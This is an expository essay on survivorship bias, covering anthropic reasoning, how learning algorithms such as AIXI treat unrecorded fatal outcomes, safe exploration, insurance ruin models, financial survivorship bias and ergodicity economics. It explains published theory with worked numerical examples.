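Jessica Taylor's post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* tests the conclusion against two leading theories. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of all the observers in their universe. The self-indication assumption also gives extra weight to universes with more observers. In Taylor's example, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and the two are equally likely at first. Under both theories, someone alive after the cold war should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1. The theories disagree about the probabilities beforehand but agree afterwards, because the surviving worlds all have the same population.

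Taylor's example has only one inhabited world. The choice of theory can matter when there are many worlds that all face the same hazard. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes that observers should treat their own existence and memories as if they had learned of them from a simulation of a universe. The simulation would return the details of one observer, drawn at random from all those that arose, or a report that there were none. This closely resembles asking the depot for the log of some survivor.

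The same mathematics applies here. If there are N suitable planets, and each has a chance s of producing observers, the likelihood of one's own existence is proportional to 1 − (1 − s)^N. One's existence is therefore evidence only against hypotheses that make observers unlikely to arise anywhere.

Brewer and colleagues apply the formula to the abundance of life, but it also applies to catastrophes that strike before observers evolve. Suppose each planet has either a 37% or a 99% chance of escaping sterilisation long enough for observers to evolve, and that observers always appear on planets that escape. If there is only one planet, an observer who started with 50% on each hypothesis should lower the probability of the more dangerous one to 27%, but if there are thousands of planets, the observer should stay at 50%. By this formula, Tegmark and Bostrom were right to distrust the Earth's long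 survival as evidence of safety if there are many planets like it.

Radford Neal's earlier rule gives 27% regardless of the number of planets. It takes as evidence that someone with exactly these memories exists, which is more probable when there are more observers. Brewer and colleagues reject the rule because it leads too easily to the conclusion that life is common. Under the rule, someone who began with no idea how common life is, even to an order of magnitude, would conclude merely from existing that life almost certainly arises on more than one in 1,000 suitable planets.

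Survival counts as evidence of safety even under the rule from Brewer and colleagues if observers were already living on the planets when the danger struck, as humans were during the Cold War. The likelihood is then the proportion of all observers who live after the danger. If there are many planets, and each surviving planet has as many people before the danger as after it, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis falls from 50% to 35%. It would stay at 50% only if people counted themselves as random members of the survivors alone. Brewer and colleagues advise against using a group narrower than the question requires.

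Thomas's conclusion is therefore much more secure for dangers that threatened existing observers than for dangers that would have prevented observers from evolving. For the latter, whether a survivor should correct its estimate still depends on an unsettled theory of self-locating belief. None of this affects the company's robots, because the owner knows which robot is which and how many set out.

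### Errors that all point the same way

Another objection is that it seems reckless to base decisions on a method that is bound to mislead survivors in dangerous places. Only agents with a clean record survive to make decisions, and a clean record is always evidence of safety. Survivors in dangerous places will therefore all underestimate the danger, as anyone could have predicted before the first trip.

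Suppose each of the company's 1,356 survivors must make one more trip. Each can take its usual route, whose hazard is either 1% or 0.01%, or a different route with a known hazard of 0.4%. Before any trips, the average hazard of the usual route was 0.505%, which would favour the alternative. After 100 safe trips it is about 0.28%, so every survivor takes the usual route, which is the wrong choice for the 366 in dangerous districts.

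But the company expects to lose 3.8 robots if they all take the usual route and 5.4 if they all take the alternative. Trusting their records hurts the robots in dangerous districts, but it helps the far more numerous robots in safe districts by a larger amount. The survivors cannot tell which group they are in, and the company would lose more robots if a rule made all of them discount their safe trips.

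This defence assumes the starting odds were right. Suppose the designers gave each hazard a probability of 50%, but every district actually has a hazard of 1%. After 100 trips, all the survivors assign the true hazard a probability of 27%. Of 1,000 robots, the six or seven that survive 500 trips assign it 0.7%. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, also grows more confident that it will survive the longer it survives.

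Someone flipping a coin would soon see enough heads to correct a bad starting guess. But the surviving robots can only log more safe trips, and each one makes them more confident in a wrong estimate of the hazard. They would need to know how many robots had set out with them to discover the mistake.

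## What learning algorithms do with a record that contains no fatal outcome

Unlike the robots in the last example, many learning algorithms begin with no estimate of the danger. How they treat a danger missing from their data depends on what they compute.

The simplest model of an environment is a table of counts. For each action, the learner counts how often each result followed and divides by the number of attempts. After 100 safe trips through the crowd, the table gives delivery a probability of 100/100 and destruction 0/100. A planner that relies on the table will treat the crowd as perfectly safe, no matter how many steps ahead it plans.

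A common repair is to add one imaginary trip for each possible result, which raises the estimated probability of destruction after 100 safe trips to 1/102. This is close to the true 1%, but only by luck. After 500 safe trips the same rule gives 1/502, or about 0.2%, although the hazard has not changed. The repair also requires the designer to list destruction as a possible result.

Value-based learners don't need a table of results. They store an estimate of the total future reward from a course of action, and after each step they move it part of the way towards a target:

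new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of next state − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 per trip, a robot that completes every trip learns a value of 90/(1 − 0.99), or 9,000 points, for always taking the crowd route and 8,000 for always taking the safe one. If each trip by the crowd route has a 1% chance of being fatal, and a fatal trip earns zero points, the true value of always taking that route is about 4,480.

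A fatal trip would supply a target of zero. With a learning rate of 10%, one such update would lower the estimate for the crowd route from 9,000 to 8,100, and a second in a row would lower it to 7,290, below the safe route. The learner never makes these updates if the robot does not return or if its software discards final steps. Each safe trip supplies a target of 90 + 0.99 × 9,000 = 9,000, which matches the current estimate, so the prediction error is zero and learning appears complete.

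A distributional learner estimates the whole spread of possible returns, which can help it notice rare disasters only if they appear in its data. In this example, the true returns from the crowd route are spread almost evenly between 0 and 9,000, because some robots are lost early and others late. From the survivors' data, the learner estimates a single spike at 9,000, so a risk-averse measure such as CVaR has no bad tail to act on. The correction in *Arrive and Survive* restores the weight that a fall removes, but it has a similar limit because Li and colleagues treat any stretch of time without an observed failure as survived.

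A Bayesian learner starts from prior probabilities and updates them, as the company's surviving robots did. When the data contain no deaths, the possibility of death has to come from the prior. Safe trips can make a hazard less probable without ruling it out, but if the prior gives a hazard zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability. The figure of 1/102 is the Bayesian estimate for a learner that initially considered every hazard level from 0 to 100% equally likely.

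### AIXI and the missing probability

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, assigns a weight to every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones, and revises the weights as observations arrive. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

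Some of the programs stop producing observations at some point, and no algorithm can identify them all. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying:

probability of death = 1 − sum of the probabilities of all possible next observations

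If a robot assigns probability 0.70 to arriving on time and 0.29 to arriving late, the missing 0.01 is its probability of death. This interpretation fits the mathematics of AIXI, which chooses each action in response to its latest observation and so cannot act again if no observation comes.

Reinforcement learning more often represents death as an absorbing state. Martin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to representing death as missing probability for an agent that maximises expected reward, provided the absorbing state gives zero reward. They copy an environment with missing probability and assign that probability to a special "death" observation, which then repeats forever with zero reward. Every policy has the same value in both environments because histories without a death are equally probable in both and all rewards after a death are zero.

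Destruction implicitly receives a reward of zero, so lowering all the other rewards can make it the best outcome. Suppose the designer subtracts 100 points from the reward for every trip, so that the crowd route gives −10 and the safe route −20. The crowd route is still 10 points better than the safe one, but both are now worse than destruction. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are all negative.

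AIXI can learn about its environment only from histories it survives. For each risky environment, Martin and colleagues define a safe twin, which produces the same observations in the same proportions but scales their probabilities up to total one, leaving no chance of death. The twin gives a higher probability to surviving each risky step, so every survival shifts the odds towards the twin, and only AIXI's death could shift them back. With a 1% hazard, each trip AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment relative to its twin by 0.99, so AIXI loses its belief in the danger much as the surviving robots did.

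Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it takes, tends to zero whatever the true chance is. They show that the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the safe twin's have a finite expected total over all time, so the differences must shrink towards zero. Because the twin never predicts a death, AIXI's estimate must shrink towards zero too. The proof relies on AIXI's particular prior, which gives some weight to the safe twin of every computable environment. Under a constant 1% hazard no robot lives for ever, so the theorem describes the limit the estimate approaches as a surviving history grows longer.

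The result does not cover actions that AIXI avoids. In another example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is always fatal. AIXI never jumps, and as long as it takes the safe action, the risky environment and its twin make identical predictions. The odds between them therefore never change, and AIXI can go on believing that the jump would kill it. A robot that always took the safe route would likewise keep its initial belief about how dangerous the crowd is, while a robot that survived many trips through the crowd would come to believe it was safe.

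Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the probability that goes missing when a hypothesis stops making predictions should represent death. They know of no strong argument that a hypothesis stopping tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. One way to handle that ignorance is to assume the worst possible continuation.

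An agent that assumes the worst about what follows the end of an interaction values actions the same way as one that treats the end as death, if the worst case is zero reward for ever. The values can differ if the lowest possible reward is above zero. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action safely gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If ending means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. But if the agent assumes that it would still receive the lowest available reward of 1 per step after the interaction ends, the risky action is worth 4/3 and the agent chooses it. A designer who took the list of possible rewards from surviving robots' logs could cause the same error, because every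 completed trip earns at least 80 points.

### The anvil argument

Writers on AI alignment forums have argued that AIXI, a theoretical learning agent, might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that send it observations from outside, and none of them contains AIXI's own computation. It could therefore predict that an anvil will crush a particular computer without inferring that its own observations will stop.

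An obvious fix is to include programs that halt. Supporters of the argument reply that a program which reproduces all past observations and then halts needs more instructions than one that continues, so AIXI would give it less weight, and no past observation would favour it. Critics answer that AIXI's standard definition already allows observations to stop, and that this accounts for the missing probability. They add that an agent which loses reward near fire or acid could learn to protect its body, though this helps only with dangers that lower its reward before they kill it.

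The argument that AIXI might fail to protect itself has mostly been informal, and it does not prove that AIXI would destroy itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state such failures precisely and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

A broader reply is that any agent that learns by trial and error faces the anvil problem when some outcomes are irreversible. An agent could have a complete description of its own hardware and still not know which liquids would dissolve it. If it had to find out by trying them, it would not survive to use the answer. Humans avoid most such experiments because they have inborn fears and can see what kills other people.

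In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because any action it has neglected might lead to a better reward. The paper proves that, for such an agent, every conceivable event either happens eventually or becomes permanently inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it can no longer cause its own destruction.

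The theorem assumes that the agent cannot obtain near-maximal reward for ever, because an agent that could would have a reason to stop exploring. Its standard of optimality is also weak, since an agent in a trap counts as optimal if it could do no better from inside the trap. The theorem does not show that AIXI would drop the anvil, because AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward.

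Most learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and in effect they try every behaviour. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without this assumption, an algorithm in general either keeps asking a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, however, the agent can stay safe while the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero.

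*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn reward. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help in unfamiliar situations. For the delivery robot, a familiar route would have to be one that the mentor has already advised on, not one that the robot has merely survived.

### The hot stove effect

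A learner that survives a bad experience often errs in the opposite direction, toward too much caution. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after this remark. They argue that people and organisations can look averse to risk simply because they repeat what has worked, which biases them against options that seemed bad at first.

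The bias arises because the learner's estimates determine which data it collects. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that a learner that underestimates an option stops choosing it, so the error remains, whereas a learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error. Denrell extends the theory to learners that sample a disappointing option less often without abandoning it.

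Suppose the delivery robots can also take a hill route, which never damages them. Depending on the traffic, a trip earns 120 or 60 points with equal probability, an average of 90. Each robot tries the route and keeps using it until the average it has observed there falls below the safe route's 80. Half the robots stop after one trip. Others stop later after a run of bad traffic, and in the long run about 62% of all the robots abandon the hill route, although it is better on average. Those robots all underestimate the route, and they never correct the error because they don't take it again.

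The crowd route has almost the same average reward per attempted trip as the hill, but a bad trip through the crowd destroys the robot. No survivor has a record of such a trip, so survivors never lower their estimate of the crowd route. Because they do have records of bad trips over the hill, many would avoid the harmless hill and keep using the deadly crowd route.

### Offline learning and the survival instinct

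Survivors' data can also make a learner safer. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of past experience, without trying new actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the need to estimate the consequences of unseen actions the central danger of offline learning. To address this, many offline algorithms use pessimism, giving low values to actions likely to lead outside the data.

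Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimistic algorithms can behave well even with the wrong rewards. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. The recorded runs in one dataset lasted 457 steps on average. A pessimistic algorithm trained on these data with every reward set to zero stayed upright for almost all of a possible 1,000 steps. It lasted 998 steps with the rewards reversed, so that good hopping counted as bad, and 840 with the correct rewards.

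A run ends when the hopping robot falls, so the long runs contain mostly good hopping. A pessimistic algorithm favours actions that keep the robot within the data for as long as possible, which means staying upright. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. This tendency did not help with a simulated running robot whose recorded runs all had the same length, because staying within the data did not favour good behaviour over bad.

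For the hopping robot, Li and colleagues deleted the final step of every fall from the data. If the data include a fallen state that continues forever, the agent can stay within the data by falling. Without those final steps, an action that leads to a fall looks unfamiliar, and the algorithm avoids it. The paper proves that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will visit only safe states with high probability. This could be useful in fields such as medicine, where collecting examples of harm would be unethical.

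Li and colleagues also tested the idea on 16 datasets that record a cost for unsafe steps. They deleted every step with a cost and trained two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One stayed within the safety limit on nine datasets and the other on six. The best specialised algorithm for each dataset, trained on the full data with the costs included, stayed within the limit on seven. On four tasks that involved moving in a circle, the two ordinary algorithms incurred between about 2.4 and 6 times the permitted cost. Li and colleagues suspect that these datasets are hard to learn safe behaviour from, and describe the results as preliminary.

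The protection fails when a familiar action carries the unrecorded hazard. In the hopping robot's simulator, each action in a given state always has the same result, so deleting a fall also deletes the example of the action that caused it. On the crowd route, the same action leads to delivery 99 times and destruction once, so deleting the fatal trip leaves 99 examples that make the action look safe. The theory assumes that the next states in the data follow the environment's true probabilities, but those in the survivors' logs do not.

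Pessimistic algorithms could then make the robot's choice worse. Some subtract a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action that appears n times in the data. If the survivors' logs contain 36,600 trips through the crowd and 100 by the safe route, the penalty on the safe route is about 19 times larger, and the learner would avoid that route because few robots had tried it.

Some recent work on offline learning therefore adds failures to the data. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses successful runs to teach a robot what to do and collisions to mark regions it should avoid. According to the paper, mixing the two without distinguishing them can make the robot either too cautious or biased towards unsafe behaviour.

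*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) goes further and produces failures on purpose. The researchers added noise to the actions of a trained robot policy and collected between 20,000 and 200,000 sequences containing failures, which they used to train a model of the robot's environment. They also supplied 120 demonstrations of recovery from near-failures. Their system then continued to learn without losing performance, while standard safe-learning methods did much worse in the same setting. Such data can show a learner what failure looks like, but they exist only because someone or something survived the failures to record them.

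## How a small error in the data becomes a large error in the probability of ruin

One accident destroys a delivery robot, but many agents can absorb losses for a while. An insurer pays claims from a reserve and fails only when the reserve runs out. In the ruin problem, an agent with a finite reserve takes repeated shocks and stops for good when the reserve reaches zero (an absorbing state). Such an agent has many losses on record, but if that record is even slightly too favourable, its estimate of the probability of ruin can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

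Without a reserve, the error stays small. If each trip has a constant hazard p, a robot's probability of ruin within T trips is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

At a hazard of 1%, the probability of ruin over 100 trips is 63.4%. If the owner underestimates the hazard by 5%, at 0.95%, the result is 61.5%, only 3% too low. In this formula, understating the hazard by 5% never understates the probability of ruin by more than 5%, but it can when the owner has a reserve.

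### An insurer's reserve

The standard model of an insurer is the Cramér-Lundberg model, which the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced in 1903. Chen (2026), in *M8 Ruin Models*, writes the insurer's capital at time t as:

U(t) = u + ct − S(t)

Here u is the initial reserve, c is the premium income per unit of time, and S(t) is the total claims up to time t. Claims arrive at random at an average rate λ, and their sizes are independent draws from one distribution. Ruin means that U(t) ever falls below zero, and ψ(u) is the probability of ruin. Ruin is certain unless premium income exceeds average claims.

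Suppose claim sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that small claims are common and a claim larger than x has probability e^(−x/m). The probability of ruin is then exactly:

ψ(u) = (λm/c) × e^(−Ru), where R = 1/m − λ/c

Suppose an insurer has a reserve of 20 and premium income of 1.2, and its claims arrive at rate 1 with a mean size of 1. R is 1 − 1/1.2, or 0.167, and the probability of ruin is 3.0%. If the insurer's record understates the mean claim by 5%, at 0.95, R appears to be 0.219 and the probability of ruin 1.0%.

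Actuaries call R the adjustment coefficient. It depends on the gap between income and average claims, which is much smaller than either. In this example, the insurer gains 0.2 per unit of time, but underestimating claims by 5% makes the gain look like 0.25 and raises the estimate of R by 32%.

The reserve then multiplies the error in R, because R is in an exponent. Each extra unit of reserve really cuts the probability of ruin by 15.4%, but the insurer believes that it cuts it by 19.7%. Over 20 units, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly three. A larger reserve makes the insurer safer but makes its estimate relatively worse:

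| Reserve | True probability of ruin | Estimate with mean claim 5% too low | True value divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3% | 79.2% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 15.7% | 8.8% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.0 |
| 40 | 0.106% | 0.012% | 8.6 |

An insurer that wanted to keep its probability of ruin at 1% would need a reserve of 26.5, but it would think 19.9 was enough.

If every claim above about 4.5 were missing, the record would lack only 1.1% of its claims, but the average of the rest would be 5% too low, at 0.95. Chance alone can also cause an error this large. With 400 claims on record and none missing, the average is at least 5% too low about one time in six.

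### Large claims that nobody has seen

For many other claim distributions there is no simple exact formula, but Lundberg's inequality gives an upper bound:

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

R is now the positive solution of λ(M(R) − 1) = cR, where M(R) is the average of e^(RX) over claims of size X. A claim's contribution to this average grows exponentially with its size, so even very rare large claims can change R considerably.

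Suppose one claim in 1,000 is for 20 units and the rest follow the original exponential distribution. R falls from 0.167 to 0.112, and the upper bound on the probability of ruin rises from 3.6% to 10.6%. About two-thirds of insurers with 400 claims on record would never have seen a 20-unit claim. The share would be higher among surviving insurers, because such a claim would ruin any insurer with less than 20 units of capital when it arrived.

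Henkes, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Decision-Centric Large Deviations for Data-Driven Capital Buffers in Ruin Models*, prove a general result about this problem. They consider an insurer that assumes only some minimum value for R and otherwise relies on its data. However good the data look, they are consistent with a tiny probability of a loss so large that R would be almost at the minimum. Once the record is long enough, the insurer's safe reserve therefore depends only on the assumed minimum and the target. To benefit from good data, the insurer must also assume a stronger limit on the probability of very large losses, which it cannot infer from a record without them.

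Even unbiased errors in R raise the average probability of ruin. Suppose half of a group of insurers underestimate the mean claim by 5% and half overestimate it by 5%, and each holds the reserve that its estimate requires for a 1% probability of ruin. The true probability is 3.0% for those that underestimate and 0.16% for those that overestimate. The average is about 1.6%, above the intended 1%, because underestimating raises the probability by more than overestimating lowers it.

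Henkes and colleagues show that an insurer that puts an estimated R into the formula misses its target probability of ruin whenever that target shrinks exponentially as its data grow. A slightly optimistic estimate reduces the reserve in proportion to the error, while the probability of such an estimate falls only with the square of the error, so small optimistic errors always do some harm. If the target stays fixed, the problem disappears with enough data. The problem is therefore greatest for an agent that has a short record and wants a very small probability of ruin.

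The probability of ruin can also be underestimated when the record has the right average. *A ruin model with a resampled environment* (Constantinescu, Delsing and colleagues, 2019) models conditions, such as the claim rate, that change at random times, as they might with the weather or the economy. Using average conditions in the standard formula typically led to a significant underestimate of the risk. In the insurance example, if the mean claim is permanently either 0.95 or 1.05, with equal probability, it is still 1 on average, but the average probability of ruin is 4.5% instead of 3.0%.

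### The growth rates of survivors

An insurer's drift, the average rate at which its capital grows, is its premiums minus its average claims. Investors estimate a similar quantity from past returns, and survival can bias their estimate directly.

Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) show in *Survival* that studying only securities that survived generally creates a false relationship between return and risk. A volatile investment needs better luck to avoid failure, so volatile survivors tend to have unusually good recorded returns. They also find that a surviving market's average return is higher near the start of its history than near the end. They apply the argument to the equity premium puzzle, the difficulty of explaining why American shares have earned so much more than safe assets.

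Amaya, Boudreault and McLeish (2019), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of first-passage structural credit risk models*, calculate the size of the bias for a firm that defaults when the value of its assets first falls to a fixed barrier L, such as the amount it owes. The firm's record ends at default. Until then, the value of its assets grows at an average rate μ, called the drift, and fluctuates randomly and continuously with volatility σ.

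The calculation uses logarithms. Let z₀ be the logarithm of the firm's initial assets divided by L. This logarithm has drift ν = μ − σ²/2. The naive estimate of ν is the total change in the logarithm divided by the length of the record, T. Among survivors, it is too high on average by:

bias = (2z₀ / TS) × e^(−2z₀ν/σ²) × Φ((νT − z₀) / (σ√T))

S is the probability of surviving to time T, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The product of the last two factors is the probability that the assets would touch the barrier but be back above it at time T if default did not stop the process.

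In the paper's example, a firm has assets of 150, a barrier of 100, a volatility of 30% and a true drift of 5% a year. Over one year, it has an 83% chance of surviving and an 8.7% chance of touching the barrier and recovering. The bias in the estimated drift is 0.81 × 0.087 / 0.83, or about 0.085. The estimate is therefore 13.5% on average instead of 5%, which lowers the estimated one-year default probability from 17% to 11%.

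The same formula illustrates the false link between return and risk. If the firm's volatility is 20% instead of 30%, the average estimated drift among survivors is 6.4%. Someone comparing the two groups would conclude that the riskier firms grew twice as fast, although both have a true drift of 5%.

Errors in drift enter an exponent, as they did for the insurer. If ν is positive and the barrier never moves, the firm's probability of ever defaulting is e^(−2z₀ν/σ²). For the firm with 30% volatility, this probability is 96% at the true drift but 44% at the expected naive estimate.

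A longer record removes the bias only if ν is zero or positive. If ν is negative, the firm is certain to fail eventually, but Amaya and colleagues prove that the naive estimate of ν tends to zero as the record of survival gets longer. A survivor must have finished above the barrier, so its total fall is limited however long the record is. A firm that started 50% above the barrier and survived 100 years cannot show an average logarithmic decline of more than 0.4% a year.

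A process that is certain to fail therefore looks as if it has no drift if it has survived long enough. Suppose the drift ν is really −10% a year, and a surviving firm again has assets of 150 and a barrier of 100. Its probability of default in the next year is about 27%, but an analyst who assumes ν is zero will calculate 18%.

The insurer in the earlier example has a positive drift and a 97% chance of surviving forever, so its own survival would hardly distort a long record. An error of 5% would more probably come from missing claims or too small a sample of claims. Survivorship bias is large mainly for agents in serious danger, but a large reserve can magnify whatever error remains for safer agents.

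Estimating volatility causes much less trouble in this model. In simulations where more than half the firms defaulted, survivors' daily data gave almost exactly the right volatility. But the model has no sudden jumps, so no single large loss can be missing from the record. The insurer's record can be missing the rare claim for 20.

### Evidence from funds and stock markets

In real data, the bias also depends on what causes a failure. *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, covers 2,071 American mutual funds between 1962 and 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. Looking only at survivors overstated annual performance by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples and by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years.

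The annual bias tends to grow with the length of the sample, though more and more slowly, because funds seem to close after several poor years. Each year's return then affects several decisions about whether to close the fund, and a short sample ends before some of those decisions. If one bad year were enough to close a fund, the annual bias would be the same in samples of any length.

Researchers dispute whether survival explains much of the high return on American shares. Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, derive a relationship between a market's chance of surviving and the average bias in its returns. They argue that a large bias would require an unrealistically high chance of the American market failing, so the actual bias is probably not significant.

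Amaya and colleagues calculate a similar pattern for firms. For a firm with assets at three times the barrier and a true drift of 10%, the bias over ten years is 1.8 percentage points a year, and the probability of default is 11%. If the true drift is 20%, the bias falls to 0.35 points and the probability of default to 1.8%.

A small bias in average returns can accompany a large error in the estimated probability of bad outcomes. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, estimated the chance that an investor in shares would lose money after inflation over 30 years. The estimate was 1.2% using American data alone, but 12.1% using data from 39 developed countries, which included periods of war, hyperinflation and stock exchange closure. To limit survivorship bias, they chose countries using measures of economic development that would plausibly have been available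 at the time.

Survivorship bias may not explain all of the tenfold gap. Even a century of American data contains only about three separate 30-year periods, so chance could account for some of it, and America may have had better prospects than other countries from the start. As with investment funds, the wider sample matters more to an investor who thinks all the countries share the same prospects.

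### What correction costs

Amaya and colleagues also test the obvious correction. Since an analyst can only study firms that survived, the correction uses the likelihood of each firm's record given that the firm survived. The analyst divides the ordinary likelihood by the probability of survival, S, and chooses the drift that maximizes the result.

This correction overshoots. For the firm with assets of 150, the average results are:

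| | Drift | One-year default probability |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 5% | 17% |
| Naive estimate | 13.5% | 11% |
| Estimate conditional on survival | −13.5% | 36% |

In the delivery robot example, dividing by the probability of survival discards the evidence from the safe trips. If the hazard per trip is p, the likelihood of 100 safe trips is (1 − p)^100, which is higher for lower hazards. The probability of surviving 100 trips is also (1 − p)^100, so the ratio is 1 for every hazard. If a robot started with even odds of being in a dangerous district, its estimate would therefore stay at 50% after 100 safe trips instead of falling to 27%.

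A firm's record also contains the value of its assets, so the conditional likelihood still gives some information about the drift. But survival is more probable at a high drift, and dividing by S discards this evidence. The firm has an 83% chance of surviving the year at a drift of 5% and a 64% chance at −13.5%, so the division raises the likelihood of the lower drift relative to the higher one by a factor of about 1.3.

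The method also gives poor estimates for firms that finish close to the barrier. It sets the estimated drift to the value at which the average survivor would finish where this firm did. As the firm's final value approaches the barrier, the estimate falls without limit, even if the true drift is reasonably high.

A few such firms can dominate the average. For firms that start only 10% above the barrier and have a true drift of 10%, the average conditional estimate after one year is −14.6%, but the median is 5.0%. Much of the overshoot therefore comes from the estimator's bias in small samples, in addition to the loss of evidence from conditioning.

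To remove the remaining bias, Amaya and colleagues calculate the average conditional estimate that survivors would produce at each possible true drift, then choose the drift whose average matches the estimate they obtained. For the firms that start 10% above the barrier, the average corrected estimate is 12.4%, close to the true 10%. But the median becomes 23%, so a typical firm's estimate is now too high.

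They applied all three methods to 13,794 American firms between 1979 and 2016, basing each estimate on the previous 12 months of share prices. In the recession of the early 1980s, a company's one-year default probability was 15% by the naive method, 40% by the conditional method and 25% after removing the bias. At the worst point of the 1990–91 recession, the figures for a firm riskier than 90% of the others were, in the same order, 45%, 85% and 60%. A bank that set its capital by these figures would hold very different amounts depending on the method.

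Even the debiased estimates are uncertain. In a simulation, a firm with assets at twice the barrier and a true drift of 10% had a 1.4% chance of defaulting within a year. With ten years of data, the middle 80% of debiased estimates ran from 0.4% to 3.5%. The conditional method gave a range of 0.4% to 8%. Both methods also require the analyst to know where the barrier is.

The debiased figure may not be the right one for a lender to use. Amaya and colleagues judge each method by its average result among survivors with the same true drift. As Stambaugh showed for investment funds, an estimate can fail that test and still be the best inference from one survivor's record, unless the fates of other firms provide information about that survivor. Amaya and colleagues also leave open whether their correction improves predictions of which firms go bankrupt.

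## What ergodicity economics adds and what it leaves unsolved

A bank that estimated its default risk perfectly would still have to decide how much risk to take, and could ruin itself by maximising the wrong average. The central claim of ergodicity economics, a research programme led by Ole Peters, is that people making such choices should maximise the growth of their own wealth over time, because average wealth across all possible outcomes can rise while almost everyone loses money.

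### Two kinds of average

Suppose many agents follow the same policy, and xᵢ(t) is the reward that agent i receives at step t. The *ensemble average*, also called the expected value, holds the step fixed and averages over agents. The *time average* holds the agent fixed and averages over steps:

ensemble average at step t = [x₁(t) + x₂(t) + … + x_N(t)] / N, as N grows without limit

time average for agent i = [xᵢ(1) + xᵢ(2) + … + xᵢ(T)] / T, as T grows without limit

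Baumann and colleagues, who devised the delivery robot example, call a reward process ergodic if the two averages are equal, with probability one, for every agent and every step. An agent that earns a point whenever a fair coin lands heads has an ergodic reward, because both averages are half a point per toss.

An absorbing state breaks the equality between the average over many agents and one agent's average over time, because an agent that enters the state can never leave it. On the first trip through the crowd, the average over many robots is 89.1 points. But any robot that keeps using the route will eventually be destroyed and earn nothing afterwards, so its time average is zero.

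The ensemble average on later trips also falls towards zero, as fewer robots remain. The ensemble and time averages can differ permanently if some agents escape the danger. Suppose each robot must cross the crowd once, with a 10% risk of destruction, to reach a district where every trip is safe and earns 80 points. The ensemble average settles at 72 points a trip, while nine in ten robots average 80 over time and the others average zero.

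### The coin toss

The standard example in ergodicity economics has no absorbing state. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, consider a player whose wealth rises by 50% if a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40% if it lands tails. Mean wealth grows by 5% a round, since the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05.

After two rounds, a player who began with $100 has $225 with probability 1/4, $90 with probability 1/2 and $36 with probability 1/4. The mean is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds the mean is about $13,150 and the median is 52 cents. About 14% of players are ahead, and a few very rich ones account for most of the mean.

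The result depends on whether gains and losses scale with wealth. If the player won 50 cents or lost 40 cents every round, regardless of wealth, the average gain over time would be 5 cents a round, the same as the ensemble average. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, the time and ensemble averages are equal for the change in the logarithm of wealth instead. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore recommend maximising the expected change in wealth in the first case and the expected change in its logarithm in the second.

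A player who can choose what fraction f of wealth to stake has a long-run growth rate of:

½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

This is highest at f = 0.25. Economists call this rule for choosing the stake the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

| Stake | Growth of the mean per round | Typical growth per round | Median after 100 rounds, from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.25% | +0.6% | $186 |
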